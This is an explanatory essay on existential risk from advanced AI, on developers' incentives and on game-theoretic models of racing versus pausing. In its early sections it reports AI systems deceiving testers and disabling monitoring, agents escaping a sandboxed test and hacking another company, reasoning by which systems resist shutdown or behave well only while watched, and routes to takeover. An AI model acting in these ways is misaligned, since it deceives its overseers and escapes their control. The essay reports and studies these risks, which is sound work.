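# Frameworks for reducing existential risk from advanced AI, and whether developers' self-interest supports them

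## The risk, the developers and the proposed frameworks

Existential risk from advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is the chance that AI systems cause human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Many people who take this risk seriously also build the systems. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories include Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, the chief executives of three leading AI companies. Fortune (2023) counted more than 300 names on the first day. The leaders of Meta, which owns Facebook, had not signed, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

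All three companies kept building more capable systems while warnings from inside the industry grew more specific. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a leading safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI will kill all humans within ten years above 10%, though he called the risk from existing models low. That same month Anthropic told prospective investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It listed its shares on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion, the largest such sale in history according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). It also released two new top models that month, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, according to the Bulgarian news report *Страх от загуба на контрол*.

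It is unclear whether the signatories meant the warning. The Los Angeles Times (2023) asked at the time whether it was a marketing ploy, and sceptics argued that a company gains when the public believes its product is powerful enough to end the world. But some of these companies have since given something up for the sake of caution. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026, and Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, wrote in an essay for OpenAI that it did so "at a real competitive cost". On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pre-training its next model by at least six weeks. Pre-training is the long first stage, in which a model acquires its basic abilities. How much the delay sets Anthropic back is hard to tell from outside. Smaller research runs continue, which makes up for part of the lost time, and Anthropic's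 shares rose 5% on the day of the announcement.

The companies justify their work by saying that building AI carefully lowers the risk. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that staying out would deprive people of the benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian states. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argued that the risk of disaster depends on how people build the systems and is not fixed, and that one careful company can improve the others by its example. He tells new recruits to let the firms they turned down know which safety practice drew them to Anthropic, and says that those firms almost always become more interested in the practice. He also wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Altman and Brockman likewise call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI", but add that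 they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control of the future.

The blogger thezvi objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that a company that races to the front to set a good example also draws its rivals into a faster race. Amodei concedes much of this, agreeing that the example is more effective when the company leads and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field.

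### How an AI system could cause a catastrophe

Advanced AI here means systems that can do most intellectual work about as well as people and can carry out long tasks on their own. Superintelligence means an intellect that far surpasses people in virtually every field, including science, strategy and social skill, as defined by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* supplied much of the field's vocabulary. Researchers worry that AI may move quickly from the first to the second because it already helps to design AI, a loop they call recursive self-improvement. In the full form of this loop, a system would design and train its successor without human help. No system can do this yet, but Amodei wrote in September 2026 that AI's growing part in building the next generation had drastically sped up progress since the summer.

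The usual account of existential risk from advanced AI begins with misalignment, in which a system pursues aims its developers did not intend. Engineers can precisely specify a goal such as reducing delays on a computer network, but nobody knows how to do this for human flourishing. Developers instead train a system on examples and rewards that approximate what they want, and the system may learn slightly different aims.

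A slightly wrong aim, by itself an ordinary software fault, becomes dangerous because almost any aim is easier to achieve for a system that stays switched on, keeps its aim, and controls more money and computing power. Theorists call this instrumental convergence. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a machine sent to fetch coffee. It cannot fetch the coffee if it is switched off, so the errand alone gives it a reason to avoid being switched off. Bostrom also worries that a capable system that can tell when people are testing it may behave well until they can no longer stop it. *Navigating Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Barnes 2024), a guide for donors from the non-profit Founders Pledge, lists some of the ways such a system could then take control, which are hacking computer systems, manipulating people, gaining access to money, and developing new technologies.

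The catastrophe could be sudden or gradual. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher who also signed the 2023 statement, distinguishes decisive risks, such as an abrupt takeover, from accumulative ones, in which a series of smaller disruptions wears down society until it fails. People can also misuse AI deliberately, for instance to make a biological weapon. Some of the same remedies apply to misuse, but the argument about developers' self-interest mostly concerns accidents.

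Some of this has already happened on a small scale. In December 2024 Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found that leading models sometimes deceived people or disabled monitoring to reach a goal. The behaviour was rare, occurring in 0.3% to 10% of cases, and some of the scenarios were contrived. A more serious case came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped a supposedly isolated test of their abilities and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI realised what had happened only afterwards. No one was hurt and the damage was slight. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet by hijacking other people's computers. The incident shows that agents can attack targets nobody told them to attack, but it does not prove his forecast, which is one executive's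 extrapolation.

Many researchers doubt that any of this leads to extinction. Yann LeCun, for years the head of AI research at Facebook, argues that the instinct for self-preservation comes from the human brain and that engineers have no reason to build it into a machine. The standard reply is Russell's coffee example, in which a machine without that instinct still resists being switched off because it could not otherwise finish its task. Who is right depends largely on whether future systems will plan far enough ahead in pursuing their goals for Russell's reasoning to apply.

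Matthew Barnett, who commented on the Founders Pledge guide when it appeared, doubts a different step. He argues that even a system that wants power will usually find it rational to trade, compromise and use the courts, just as most people who want money don't steal it. This comparison works as long as the law can restrain the system, but a system that could overpower everybody else would have much less reason to bargain. Barnett answers that AI would also strengthen legal institutions, and that the first general systems will be weak, so people will have many attempts at alignment before a system becomes more powerful than the rest of humanity combined.

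The economist Robin Hanson thinks a runaway cycle of self-improvement would require one system to out-innovate the rest of the world, which he finds implausible. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) replied to the statement by arguing that, judging by the history of technology, the greatest risks come from the people who control it.

These disagreements affect how developers behave, because a developer who doesn't believe in the danger won't fear it. In 2023 LeCun worked for Meta, the company whose leaders did not sign.

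### Externalities, payoffs and equilibria

Arguments about developers' incentives rely on the economic concept of an externality, a cost or benefit of an action that falls on people other than the one who decides. Someone who doesn't bear the full cost of an activity tends to do more of it than everyone affected would choose. Barnes's guide applies this idea to AI companies, which stand to earn enormous profits while society bears the costs, much as people downstream bear the costs of a chemical plant. On the same reasoning, AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022) concludes that someone who strongly wants humanity to survive may still gamble with its survival for private gain, because most of the loss would fall on others.

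A payoff is what an outcome is worth to a particular party, counting everything that party cares about. Suppose a raffle ticket costs $2 and has a 1% chance of winning $100. The payoff is $98 for a winner and minus $2 for everyone else. Weighting each payoff by its probability gives an average of minus $1, so a buyer who cares only about money should not buy the ticket. Models of AI development apply the same calculation to the decision to build a dangerous system, which could bring a very large prize or a catastrophe. The numbers are hard to choose because nobody knows the chance of catastrophe and people differ over how bad their own death would be compared with great wealth.

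An equilibrium is a set of choices from which no party gains by changing its own choice alone. It can be stable and still be bad for everyone involved. If the front row stands up at a concert, the row behind has to stand to see, and soon the whole hall is standing, with the same view as before and sore legs. Anyone who sits down alone sees nothing, so everyone keeps standing even if they would all prefer to sit.

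Altman and Brockman describe something close to this when they complain that OpenAI increasingly makes consequential safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals keep to comparable standards. They want shared standards so that the more cautious company does not fall behind. The comparison with the concert hall is disputed because, unlike a spectator who stands up, a company that races to develop AI may endanger itself.

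### The proposed frameworks

Proposals for lowering the risk fall into six broad groups, which differ most in who has to act and what a developer gives up by cooperating.

| Family | Who must act | What it asks of a developer | What the developer gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical safety work | Researchers, inside and outside the companies | Find out how models work, train them to follow the intended aims, guard against misuse | Staff and computing power that could have gone into stronger models |
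| Company safety policies | Each company, by its own choice | Fix tests and safeguards in advance, and hold back a model that falls short | Time, and some freedom over when to release |
| Liability and insurance | Legislatures, courts and insurers | Pay for the harm its systems do, and hold cover or deposits against it | Premiums beforehand, damages afterwards |
| Sharing of gains | Companies, before any of them has won | Promise part of any extremely large profit to others | A slice of the prize |
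| Law and agreed pacing | Legislators and regulators, or the leading companies together | Accept outside testing, and slow down when rivals do | Speed, some secrecy, and the last word on its own models |
| Agreements between states | Governments, above all those of the United States and China | Keep to limits that other countries can check | A possible national lead, and more secrecy |

A company can start technical work or adopt a policy without anyone's permission, and can drop either just as easily. Laws and treaties take far longer to put in place, but they also bind competitors, so a developer that refuses to slow down alone might still welcome a rule that slows everyone.

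Actual plans usually mix the families. Amodei's November 2026 plan would turn several company practices into law, including risk assessments and outside evaluators with access much like an employee's. He would also keep existing civil liability, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), so a company that followed every AI rule could still owe damages for carelessness. He had already called for coordination with China in his September essay.

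Altman and Brockman published their plan a few hours after Amodei's. It would rely on standards that the companies agree among themselves, and Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that the plan names nobody to verify compliance and sets no penalty for breaking them. Neither plan would halt development, but in October 2025 hundreds of public figures, including Nobel laureates and AI experts, called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and the public strongly supports it.

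### The argument from self-interest

Some people think developers need much less outside pressure than these frameworks assume, because a catastrophe that killed everyone would kill the developers too. Smaller disasters bring lawsuits, lost customers and stricter rules, so the profit motive should also push companies towards safety.

If both claims are right, much of the table describes burdens on people who would have behaved well anyway. But the argument has to hold for a single developer with no rivals, who weighs great wealth against some chance of dying. It also has to hold in a race, where each developer may expect someone else to build the dangerous system if it doesn't. And the financial rewards for safety have to come early enough to affect the decision to build.

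## The argument from a developer's own survival

If only one developer were able to build superintelligence, the comparison of AI companies with a chemical plant would look weak, because the plant's owners can live upstream of their own pollution, but the developer could not escape human extinction.

### The premises

The argument that developers will therefore be careful has four premises.

1. A catastrophe that kills everyone also kills the people who run the developer.
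2. Those people value their own lives far more than anything success could add to them.
3. They know roughly how likely their system is to cause a catastrophe.
4. They can decide whether anybody builds it.

According to this argument, developers want to survive, so they won't build a system with a serious chance of killing everyone. If they build one anyway, it is mainly because they don't understand the consequences rather than because of a harmful incentive.

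The right policy depends on the cause of the problem. If developers impose risks on other people, the standard remedy is a tax on AI development or regulation with a similar effect. If they can't foresee what their systems will do over the coming decades, a tax doesn't address the problem, and governments would do better to fund research into how AI is likely to behave.

The economist James Miller, who wrote a free-market textbook, reaches a gloomier conclusion in *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers*. He adapts an example from Smith. A student hears on the news that an earthquake has killed 100,000 strangers, and at the same moment cuts off the tip of a finger while cooking. When the student's mother asks what is wrong, the student tells her about the finger. Markets usually put this self-interest to good use, but Miller thinks they fail with AI because the profits are immediate and the danger is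 global, distant and hard to understand. His example fits pollution better than extinction, because an AI catastrophe that caused extinction would kill the student too.

Miller has a better point about competition. An engineer who quits an AI company in protest will be replaced, so even people who expect the worst can justify staying. One reader replied that a chief executive's position is different because he controls the company's resources, and asked why he would keep funding more capable systems if he values his life and thinks a dangerous superintelligence is near. Miller's answer depends on the existence of rivals, so it doesn't apply to a lone developer, whose only reason to build would be the gamble itself.

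### The break-even rule

Set the value of carrying on as now at 0 and the cost of dying at 1. Let G be what success would add, measured in the same units, and let p be the chance that building ends in catastrophe. Building brings G with probability 1 − p and costs 1 with probability p, so the average payoff is

(1 − p)G − p.

A self-interested person builds when this is above zero, which is the same as

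p < G/(1 + G).

G expresses the value of success as a fraction of remaining life. For someone who expects to live another 40 years, G = 0.25 means that success would be worth ten extra years. That person accepts any risk up to 0.25/1.25, or 20%. If success were worth only two extra years, G would be 0.05 and the cutoff would fall to 0.05/1.05, just under 5%.

These numbers are a problem for the survival argument. A developer with G = 0.05 values his life twenty times as much as everything he could gain, which is surely what most of us mean by valuing life far more than success, but he would still accept a 4% chance of killing everyone.

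### Who gains and who is at risk

A founder's G is probably higher than a bystander's, because if the system works, the founder gets a fortune, power and fame on top of the cures and cheap goods that everyone gets. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) notes that people who take part in a successful launch might gain disproportionate profits and glory. In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström suspects that Amodei wants glory more than money, but Häggström infers this largely from the tone of an essay, which is thin evidence of motive.

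Suppose the founder's G is 0.25 and the public's is 0.05. For any risk between about 5% and 20%, the founder wants to build and the public wants him to stop. If he builds, he risks his own life, but he also imposes that risk on people who would refuse it.

Self-interest can also make a developer too cautious. Most of the benefit of a new medicine goes to people who had no part in inventing it, and an old or sick bystander may have much more to gain from AI than a healthy founder of forty. If the founder ignores that benefit, he may turn down a gamble the bystander would gladly take. A developer's decision can therefore have both positive and negative externalities, and it is not obvious in advance whether a lone developer would be too bold or too timid.

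In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023) models the choice for a whole society and finds that the number of people at risk does not affect the result, because each additional person shares in the gains as well as the danger. This holds only for people who are alive to receive the gains. Future generations would lose everything in an extinction, but a self-interested founder gives them no weight.

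For that reason a selfish founder can be more dangerous than a selfless one. Binder's 2021 post *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can) concludes that selfish actors who value their survival should accept riskier gambles than humanity as a whole should. Binder adds that spreading safety techniques may therefore not always reduce existential risk. For example, a founder with a break-even cutoff of 20% won't build a system with a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe. If a new technique halves that chance to 15%, he builds it, and the risk to the world from that system rises from zero to 15%.

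### Small risks and late harm

An AI Impacts page on these incentives, written mainly by Katja Grace, gives the example of someone who has to choose between deploying the largest model yet and trying to cancel the project. This person believes that models become an existential threat at some unknown scale, and puts the chance that this model has reached it at 1%. Cancelling the project would badly damage the person's career. They care a great deal about humanity's future, but not ten times as much as they care about their career.

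On these figures, the developer does better by deploying. Even if humanity's future mattered ten times as much as the career, a 1% risk to it would count for only a tenth of the career, and the developer would lose more than that by cancelling. The break-even rule gives a similar answer for someone who cares only about staying alive. At a 1% risk, success has to be worth just over 1% of a life, or about five months out of 40 years, for deployment to break even.

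But the developer faces the same choice again with the next model. If it makes thirty such decisions, each with an independent 1% chance of catastrophe, the total risk is about 26%, even though none of the decisions looked reckless.

Grace also points out that the harm may take decades to arrive. The break-even rule assumes that a failed project kills its builder at once. If the catastrophe instead comes halfway through the builder's remaining life, and the gains from building arrive evenly until then, the builder loses only half as much life and still gets half the gain. The cutoff therefore doubles to 2G/(1 + G), so someone with G = 0.25 would accept a 40% risk instead of 20%. An older founder who expects the trouble to start after his death has no selfish reason for caution except concern for his children and anyone else he loves.

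In one of Grace's more ordinary cases, a customer can pay $100 for an AI lawyer or $10,000 for a human one. Even a customer who believes that AI lawyers are slowly taking power away from humanity may well choose the AI lawyer, because a single purchase contributes so little to the problem.

She also argues that people see less reason to avoid a risk if they expect others to take it anyway. A lone developer wouldn't have this excuse, but no real developer is alone.

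Pessimism can also weaken caution by shortening the life a person expects to protect. Someone with a 2.5% chance of dying each year can expect to live about 40 more years. If they come to believe that extinction adds another 2.5% yearly risk, that falls to about 20. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) models ordinary mortality together with extinction risk, both of which lead people to discount the future, and concludes that acknowledging extinction risk reduces the incentive to prevent it.

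### What people would pay, and what they would risk

American government agencies value a life at about $10 million when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) multiplies this by a 1% risk of death to get $100,000 per person, which is more than a year of American GDP per head. His main model assumes that the extinction risk is 1% over ten years and that spending can at most halve it. Even with no weight on future generations, the optimal spending on reducing the risk in this model is almost 16% of GDP. In most of his scenarios, spending at least 1% of GDP is justified.

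So ordinary selfishness should produce a lot of caution, which is a premise of the survival argument. But Jones also thinks that society is very likely spending too little, partly because no single person can buy much safety. Someone who spends $100,000 on AI safety barely reduces the risk to their own life. A lone developer is unusual because it can remove the whole risk by doing nothing.

A developer that counted the danger to its own staff would still bear only a small fraction of the total cost. If a life is valued at $10 million, a 1% risk of death costs $100,000 per person, which comes to $500 million for a company of 5,000 people and $34 trillion for 340 million Americans. A company that expected billions in profit could compensate its staff for the danger and still make a large profit. This rough comparison leaves out the gains to everyone else. The $10 million figure also suits only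 small risks and average incomes. Rich people pay more to avoid danger, and hardly anyone would accept certain death for $10 million, so a wealthy founder would want far more than the implied $2 million before taking a 20% risk.

In the earlier paper, *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones instead asks how large a one-time extinction risk people should accept in return for AI that raises economic growth from 2% to 10% a year. To find this limit, he divides the value of the future without AI by its value with successful AI and subtracts the result from one. This is the break-even rule in another form, with G as the proportional improvement that AI brings.

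In Jones's model, the highest risk worth taking depends on how quickly the benefit of extra money shrinks as income rises, which economists measure with gamma. When gamma is 1, each doubling of income is worth the same as the last. When it is above 1, there is a limit to how good money can make a life. The table gives the highest risk worth taking for growth alone, and then for growth together with medical advances that halve the death rate.

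| Gamma | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Unlimited wealth | Unlimited wealth, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

The survival argument is strong when the only gain from taking the risk is money. With gamma at 2, even unlimited wealth doesn't justify a risk above 7.1%. Jones adds that rich people should be much less willing to take such gambles than poor people, because another dollar does so little for them. A billionaire who risks everyone's life to get richer is therefore making a mistake by his own standards.

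Halving the death rate in the model raises life expectancy from 100 years to 200 and the acceptable risk to more than a quarter. Extra years don't lose their value as extra money does, and a person can weigh them directly against the chance of dying. A founder who hopes AI will cure ageing can therefore have a large G however rich he already is.

Jones doesn't claim to know the right numbers, and his results change sharply with his assumptions. In a simpler version with gamma at 1, he finds that if the danger is 1% a year, society should run a risky AI for 40 years and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction, but if the danger is 2% a year, society should switch the AI off immediately. He also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of people, since each individual faces the same odds. Many people think extinction is worse, and he accepts that this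 could justify more caution.

### Surgery or Russian roulette

Bostrom takes the argument from longer life furthest. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient, because everyone now alive will die anyway without some medical breakthrough. Critics often compare it to Russian roulette instead. Bostrom supposes that people have 40 years left on average and that superintelligence would let them live for about 1,400, roughly the life expectancy of someone who always kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. Building it then raises life expectancy as long as the chance of killing everybody is below 97%. In the break-even rule, G is 34, because success adds 1,360 years and death takes away 40.

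The 97% depends on counting the thousandth year of life as worth as much as the next one. Bostrom concedes that most people don't value years this way, and that few would toss a coin to either double their remaining life or die immediately, even with a small bonus for heads. If every year counted equally, that bonus would make the bet worth taking, because without it G is 1 and the cutoff is exactly 50%. When he allows for this reluctance, the acceptable risks fall, though not dramatically.

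Bostrom's more elaborate models address when to launch, a more realistic question than whether to launch at all. Waiting gives safety researchers time, but people die in the meantime. With 40 years of life left on average, about 2.5% of people die each year. At a 20% risk of catastrophe, another year of waiting is worth it on his assumptions only if safety work lowers the risk by about two percentage points. The optimal delay in his models is usually a few years at most. He recommends developing the technology quickly, then pausing briefly before full deployment so that researchers can study the real system.

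I think the survival argument is most convincing here. Bostrom notes that the young and healthy can wait longer, since they are less likely to die in the meantime. Most founders of AI companies are neither old nor ill. A founder who had no rivals and cared only about living for a very long time would have a strong reason to delay the launch while safety work was still making real progress.

Häggström finds Bostrom's whole approach abhorrent. He objects that it leaves out future generations and ignores what people want. He writes that if an average person were asked what chance of dying in 2030 they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000, the answer would not be 95%, or 20%, or even 1%. He also thinks nobody should take such a step without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, which Bostrom does not discuss. Bostrom did limit *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*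 to the interests of people now alive, and in its conclusions he denies that the analysis supports any particular policy on its own.

These are good objections to using the 97% figure to decide what the world should do. They are less useful for predicting what a self-interested founder will do, because he doesn't need anybody's consent and may have unusually high hopes of a long life. Häggström fears that reading Bostrom will encourage Amodei to press ahead even faster.

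### What developers say the risk is

Some developers have estimated the danger themselves. In October 2023, Amodei told the Logan Bartlett Show podcast that the chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation might be between 10% and 25%. At an Axios event in September 2025, he gave a 25% chance that things go really, really badly. Elon Musk, founder of the AI company xAI, said at the Abundance Summit in March 2024 that AI had perhaps a 10% or 20% chance of ending humanity, and that the likely good outcome outweighed the bad one. Hubinger's estimate in September 2026 was above 10%. Outside the companies, Grace and colleagues surveyed more than 2,500 AI researchers, whose median estimate Jones gives as 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question.

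The break-even rule also gives the smallest gain that would justify a risk p, which is G = p/(1 − p). A 10% risk requires a G of about 0.11, or four and a half extra years for someone with 40 left. A 25% risk requires a G of a third, or about 13 extra years. Both gains are modest for someone who expects AI to cure most diseases. A person who believes these estimates and very much wants to live can therefore build AI anyway without misjudging their own interests. Musk's remark implies he thinks his own G is large enough.

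The estimates don't correspond exactly to p. Amodei's includes disasters that most people, including him, would survive. The estimates also cover the danger from everybody's AI, while a founder's decision depends on the danger that his own company adds, which may even be negative if Amodei is right about setting an example. A founder can also state a probability in an interview without giving anything up. Jones remarks in *What point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise*, an article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), that people such as Altman acknowledge that AI could be both more important than electricity and more dangerous than nuclear weapons, but acknowledging this is very different from acting on it.

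### Refusing to risk death and not believing in the risk

Developers may go ahead because they accept the risk or because they don't think there is one. The survival argument tends not to distinguish between these reasons. LeCun may value his life as much as anyone, but fear of death doesn't restrain people who see little or no danger. If a person puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1%, a gain worth two weeks of life is enough to make building worthwhile.

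Disbelief is also likely to be common among the people who end up in charge. Suppose ten people are in a position to found an AI company, none of them would accept a risk above 5%, and the true risk is 10%. Their estimates range from 2% to 20%. Most will decline, and those who go ahead will be the ones who most underestimated the danger. The system gets built even though all ten would have refused if they had known the true risk. Defenders of the survival argument could fairly say that ignorance was to blame, as they predicted, but more research may not cure this kind of ignorance, because the most optimistic person still makes the decision.

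A test that catches a system trying to deceive its makers might change the mind of a developer who thinks the danger is imaginary. It would do much less to sway one who already believes the risk is 20% and thinks the reward is worth it. That developer would stop only if somebody reduced the reward or penalized them for taking the risk. The two kinds of developer are hard to tell apart from outside, since both keep building. The value of Amodei's promise to stop depends on how large a risk he would still call safe.

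## Why a shared catastrophe may not stop a race

A lone developer can ensure that nobody builds a system it considers too dangerous. A developer with a rival can refuse to build the system, but the rival may go ahead anyway, and a catastrophe would kill both developers. The survival argument's fourth premise, that developers can decide whether anybody builds the system, therefore no longer holds. A self-interested developer's best choice now depends on what it expects its rival to do.

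### Two developers who can build or pause

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong by a philosophy teacher, works through a simple game in which two developers each choose to build superintelligence or to pause, without seeing the other's choice.

If both pause, each gets 0. If one builds alone, it loses control of the system with probability p, and each developer then loses D. Otherwise the builder gains V and the other loses V, under the post's assumption that the winner's gains come from the loser. If both build, each has an even chance of finishing first, and the first system determines the outcome for everyone, so the chance of catastrophe is still p. Gaining V and losing V are equally likely and cancel out, so each developer's expected payoff is −pD.

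| One developer's average payoff | Rival pauses | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 0 | −(1 − p)V − pD |
| Build | (1 − p)V − pD | −pD |

In a first example, V = 10, D = 90 and p = 5%. Building alone yields 9.5 − 4.5 = 5 on average, which beats the 0 from pausing together. If the rival builds, building yields −4.5 on average and pausing yields −14. Building is better in both cases, and the rival faces the same payoffs, so both build and each gets −4.5 instead of 0.

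This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each party does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both hold back than if both defect. The name comes from a story in which the police question two suspects separately and each gains by betraying the other. The concert hall is also a prisoner's dilemma if a person who stands while everyone else sits gets a better view.

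If p rises to 20%, building alone is worth 8 − 18 = −10, so a developer whose rival pauses should pause as well. But if the rival builds, building is worth −18 and pausing is worth −26, so the developer should build. Each does best by copying the other, a situation game theorists call a stag hunt. The name comes from two hunters who can catch a stag only if they work together, while either can catch a rabbit alone. A hunter should go after the stag if the other is likely to help, and otherwise settle for the rabbit.

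A prisoner's dilemma has one equilibrium, in which both developers build. A stag hunt has two, one where both pause and one where both build, and both developers prefer the first.

### The crossover

The game changes from one kind to the other when building alone stops being worthwhile, which happens when (1 − p)V = pD. Solving for p gives

p* = V/(V + D).

The game is a prisoner's dilemma when the probability of catastrophe is below a threshold, p*, and a stag hunt when it is above. The threshold is 50% if a catastrophe is exactly as bad as winning is good, 10% if it is 9 times as bad, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad.

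The post is partly a reply to Hunter Ash, who argues that the logic of nuclear deterrence can't carry over to AI. A country can build nuclear weapons without firing them, but people who fear superintelligence think building it is the same as firing it, and nobody can retaliate afterwards. Ash concludes that an agreement can't hold unless the chance of catastrophe is well above 50%. The post replies that this figure is right only for someone who thinks D is no larger than V, and describes a D nine times as large as V as a conservative assumption.

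A developer whose rival has paused is in the same position as a lone developer, so the break-even rule applies again, with G equal to V/D. Setting D at nine times V is reasonable for a person who wants money, but much too high for one who hopes superintelligence will cure ageing. On Bostrom's most generous assumptions, the break-even probability p* would be 97%.

Other writers reach similar conclusions about governments. Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, describe a race between states as a "trust dilemma", another name for the stag hunt. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) also models two states that can race or pause, and adds the gap between their abilities and their uncertainty about the technology.

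The bad equilibrium, in which both developers build, still remains. Against a rival who builds, a developer gets −pD by building and −(1 − p)V − pD by pausing. The −pD appears in both payoffs, so building is better by (1 − p)V, regardless of D. Making the catastrophe a thousand times worse would make both developers more eager to reach a mutual pause, but it wouldn't give either a reason to pause while the other builds.

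### Tan's preemption model

The same cancellation drives a model of the last stage of a race. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, considers two rivals who are both about to deploy AGI. Whoever deploys first is the leader and pays a cost I. The other becomes the follower and receives a share S of the prize if the system turns out to be safe. If it doesn't, both lose D. The leader's average payoff is

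(1 − S)(1 − p)V − pD − I,

and the follower's is

S(1 − p)V − pD.

Each player wants to lead when the payoff from leading is larger than the payoff from following. The term −pD appears in both payoffs, so it drops out of the comparison, which Tan calls the cancellation effect. If the winner takes everything (S = 0), leading beats following whenever V is greater than I/(1 − p), which Tan calls the preemption threshold.

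The survival threshold is the value of V at which deploying becomes better than nobody deploying. Tan also calculates the threshold for a planner who cares equally about both players, which is higher still because the planner counts the loss once for each player. The table gives all three thresholds for S = 0, I = 1 and p = 10%.

| Threshold for V | Formula | D = 100 | D = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
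| Preemption | I/(1 − p) | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Survival | (I + pD)/(1 − p) | 12.2 | 23.3 |
| Planner | (I + 2pD)/(1 − p) | 23.3 | 45.6 |

Suppose D is 100 and the prize is worth 5. The leader's average payoff is 4.5 − 10 − 1 = −6.5, and the follower's is −10. Both would rather nobody deployed, since each would then get 0, but each prefers −6.5 to −10 and so tries to deploy first. Tan calls the range of prize values between the preemption and survival thresholds, here 1.1 to 12.2, the "suicide region". In an article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, he describes Washington and Beijing as trapped there, each knowing that the technology is unsafe but fearing even more that the other will get it first.

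The suicide region grows with D. Tan reverses the sign in Proposition 3, stating that the preemption threshold minus the survival threshold increases with D. The quantity that increases is the survival threshold minus the preemption threshold, which equals pD/(1 − p) when S = 0. The error doesn't affect the argument. In this model, a worse catastrophe doesn't make anyone deploy sooner, because the preemption threshold stays at 1.1, but it makes more of the deployments that would have happened anyway bad bets.

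The probability of catastrophe, p, has a small effect on the preemption threshold. If p rises from 10% to 50%, that threshold rises from 1.1 to 2, because the leader is less likely to enjoy the prize. The survival threshold rises much more, from 12.2 to 102.

Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff. A country that doesn't strike first usually survives, so waiting is worth about 0. The threshold for striking has the same formula as the survival threshold, (I + pD)/(1 − p), but p is now the chance that the strike fails to prevent retaliation. A more destructive war therefore makes a first strike less attractive, whereas a worse AI catastrophe doesn't change the incentive to deploy first.

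### The developer who thinks it is safer

The cancellation is exact only if both rivals are equally dangerous. If a developer estimates its own risk at p and its rival's as higher, deploying first also protects it from the rival's more dangerous system. Tan calls the value of this protection the saviour premium, which equals D multiplied by the difference between the two risks.

If a catastrophe would mean a loss of D = 100 and deployment costs I = 1, a developer that believes it is one percentage point safer than its rival gets a premium of 1 from deploying first. That covers the whole cost of deployment, so it should deploy first even if the prize is worth nothing. With D = 200, a perceived advantage of half a point is enough. A larger D therefore pushes the developer towards racing, and the people most afraid of a catastrophe have the strongest reason to deploy before a rival they distrust.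 For the same reason, Tan doubts that a limited disaster would slow the race by itself.

He cites Amodei, Musk and Altman as leaders who justify competing in roughly this way. The reasoning holds if the rival is more dangerous and will deploy, because the world is then better off when the safer developer gets there first. But both sides can believe they are the safer one, and each then has a reason to hurry, which leaves less time for its own safety work. The premium can also be negative. A developer who thought its rival two points safer would need a prize of at least 3.3 before trying to win, instead of 1.1, though chief executives seem rarely, if ever, to say this about a competitor.

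### What the rival does if you wait

In Tan's model, the players race however large D is, while in the two-by-two game they can pause together above p*. The results differ because the models make different assumptions about the rival. Tan starts with a race already under way and assumes the rival will deploy if the first side waits. The two-by-two game also allows the rival to hold back.

Let k be the chance that the rival deploys if this developer doesn't. Waiting now costs kpD on average, rather than the full pD, so deploying first is worthwhile in Tan's model when

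V > (I + (1 − k)pD)/(1 − p).

This is the preemption threshold when k = 1 and the survival threshold when k = 0. With the numbers above and D = 100, the threshold is 2.2 when k is 90% and 6.7 when k is 50%. If I is left out, a developer should build when (1 − p)V is greater than (1 − k)pD. The two-by-two game gives the same rule if k is the chance that the rival builds.

Pausing requires a developer to trust its rival. In the earlier example with V = 10, D = 90 and p = 20%, pausing is better only if the developer thinks there is more than a 44% chance that its rival will pause too. At p = 11%, just above the crossover, it has to be about 90% sure.

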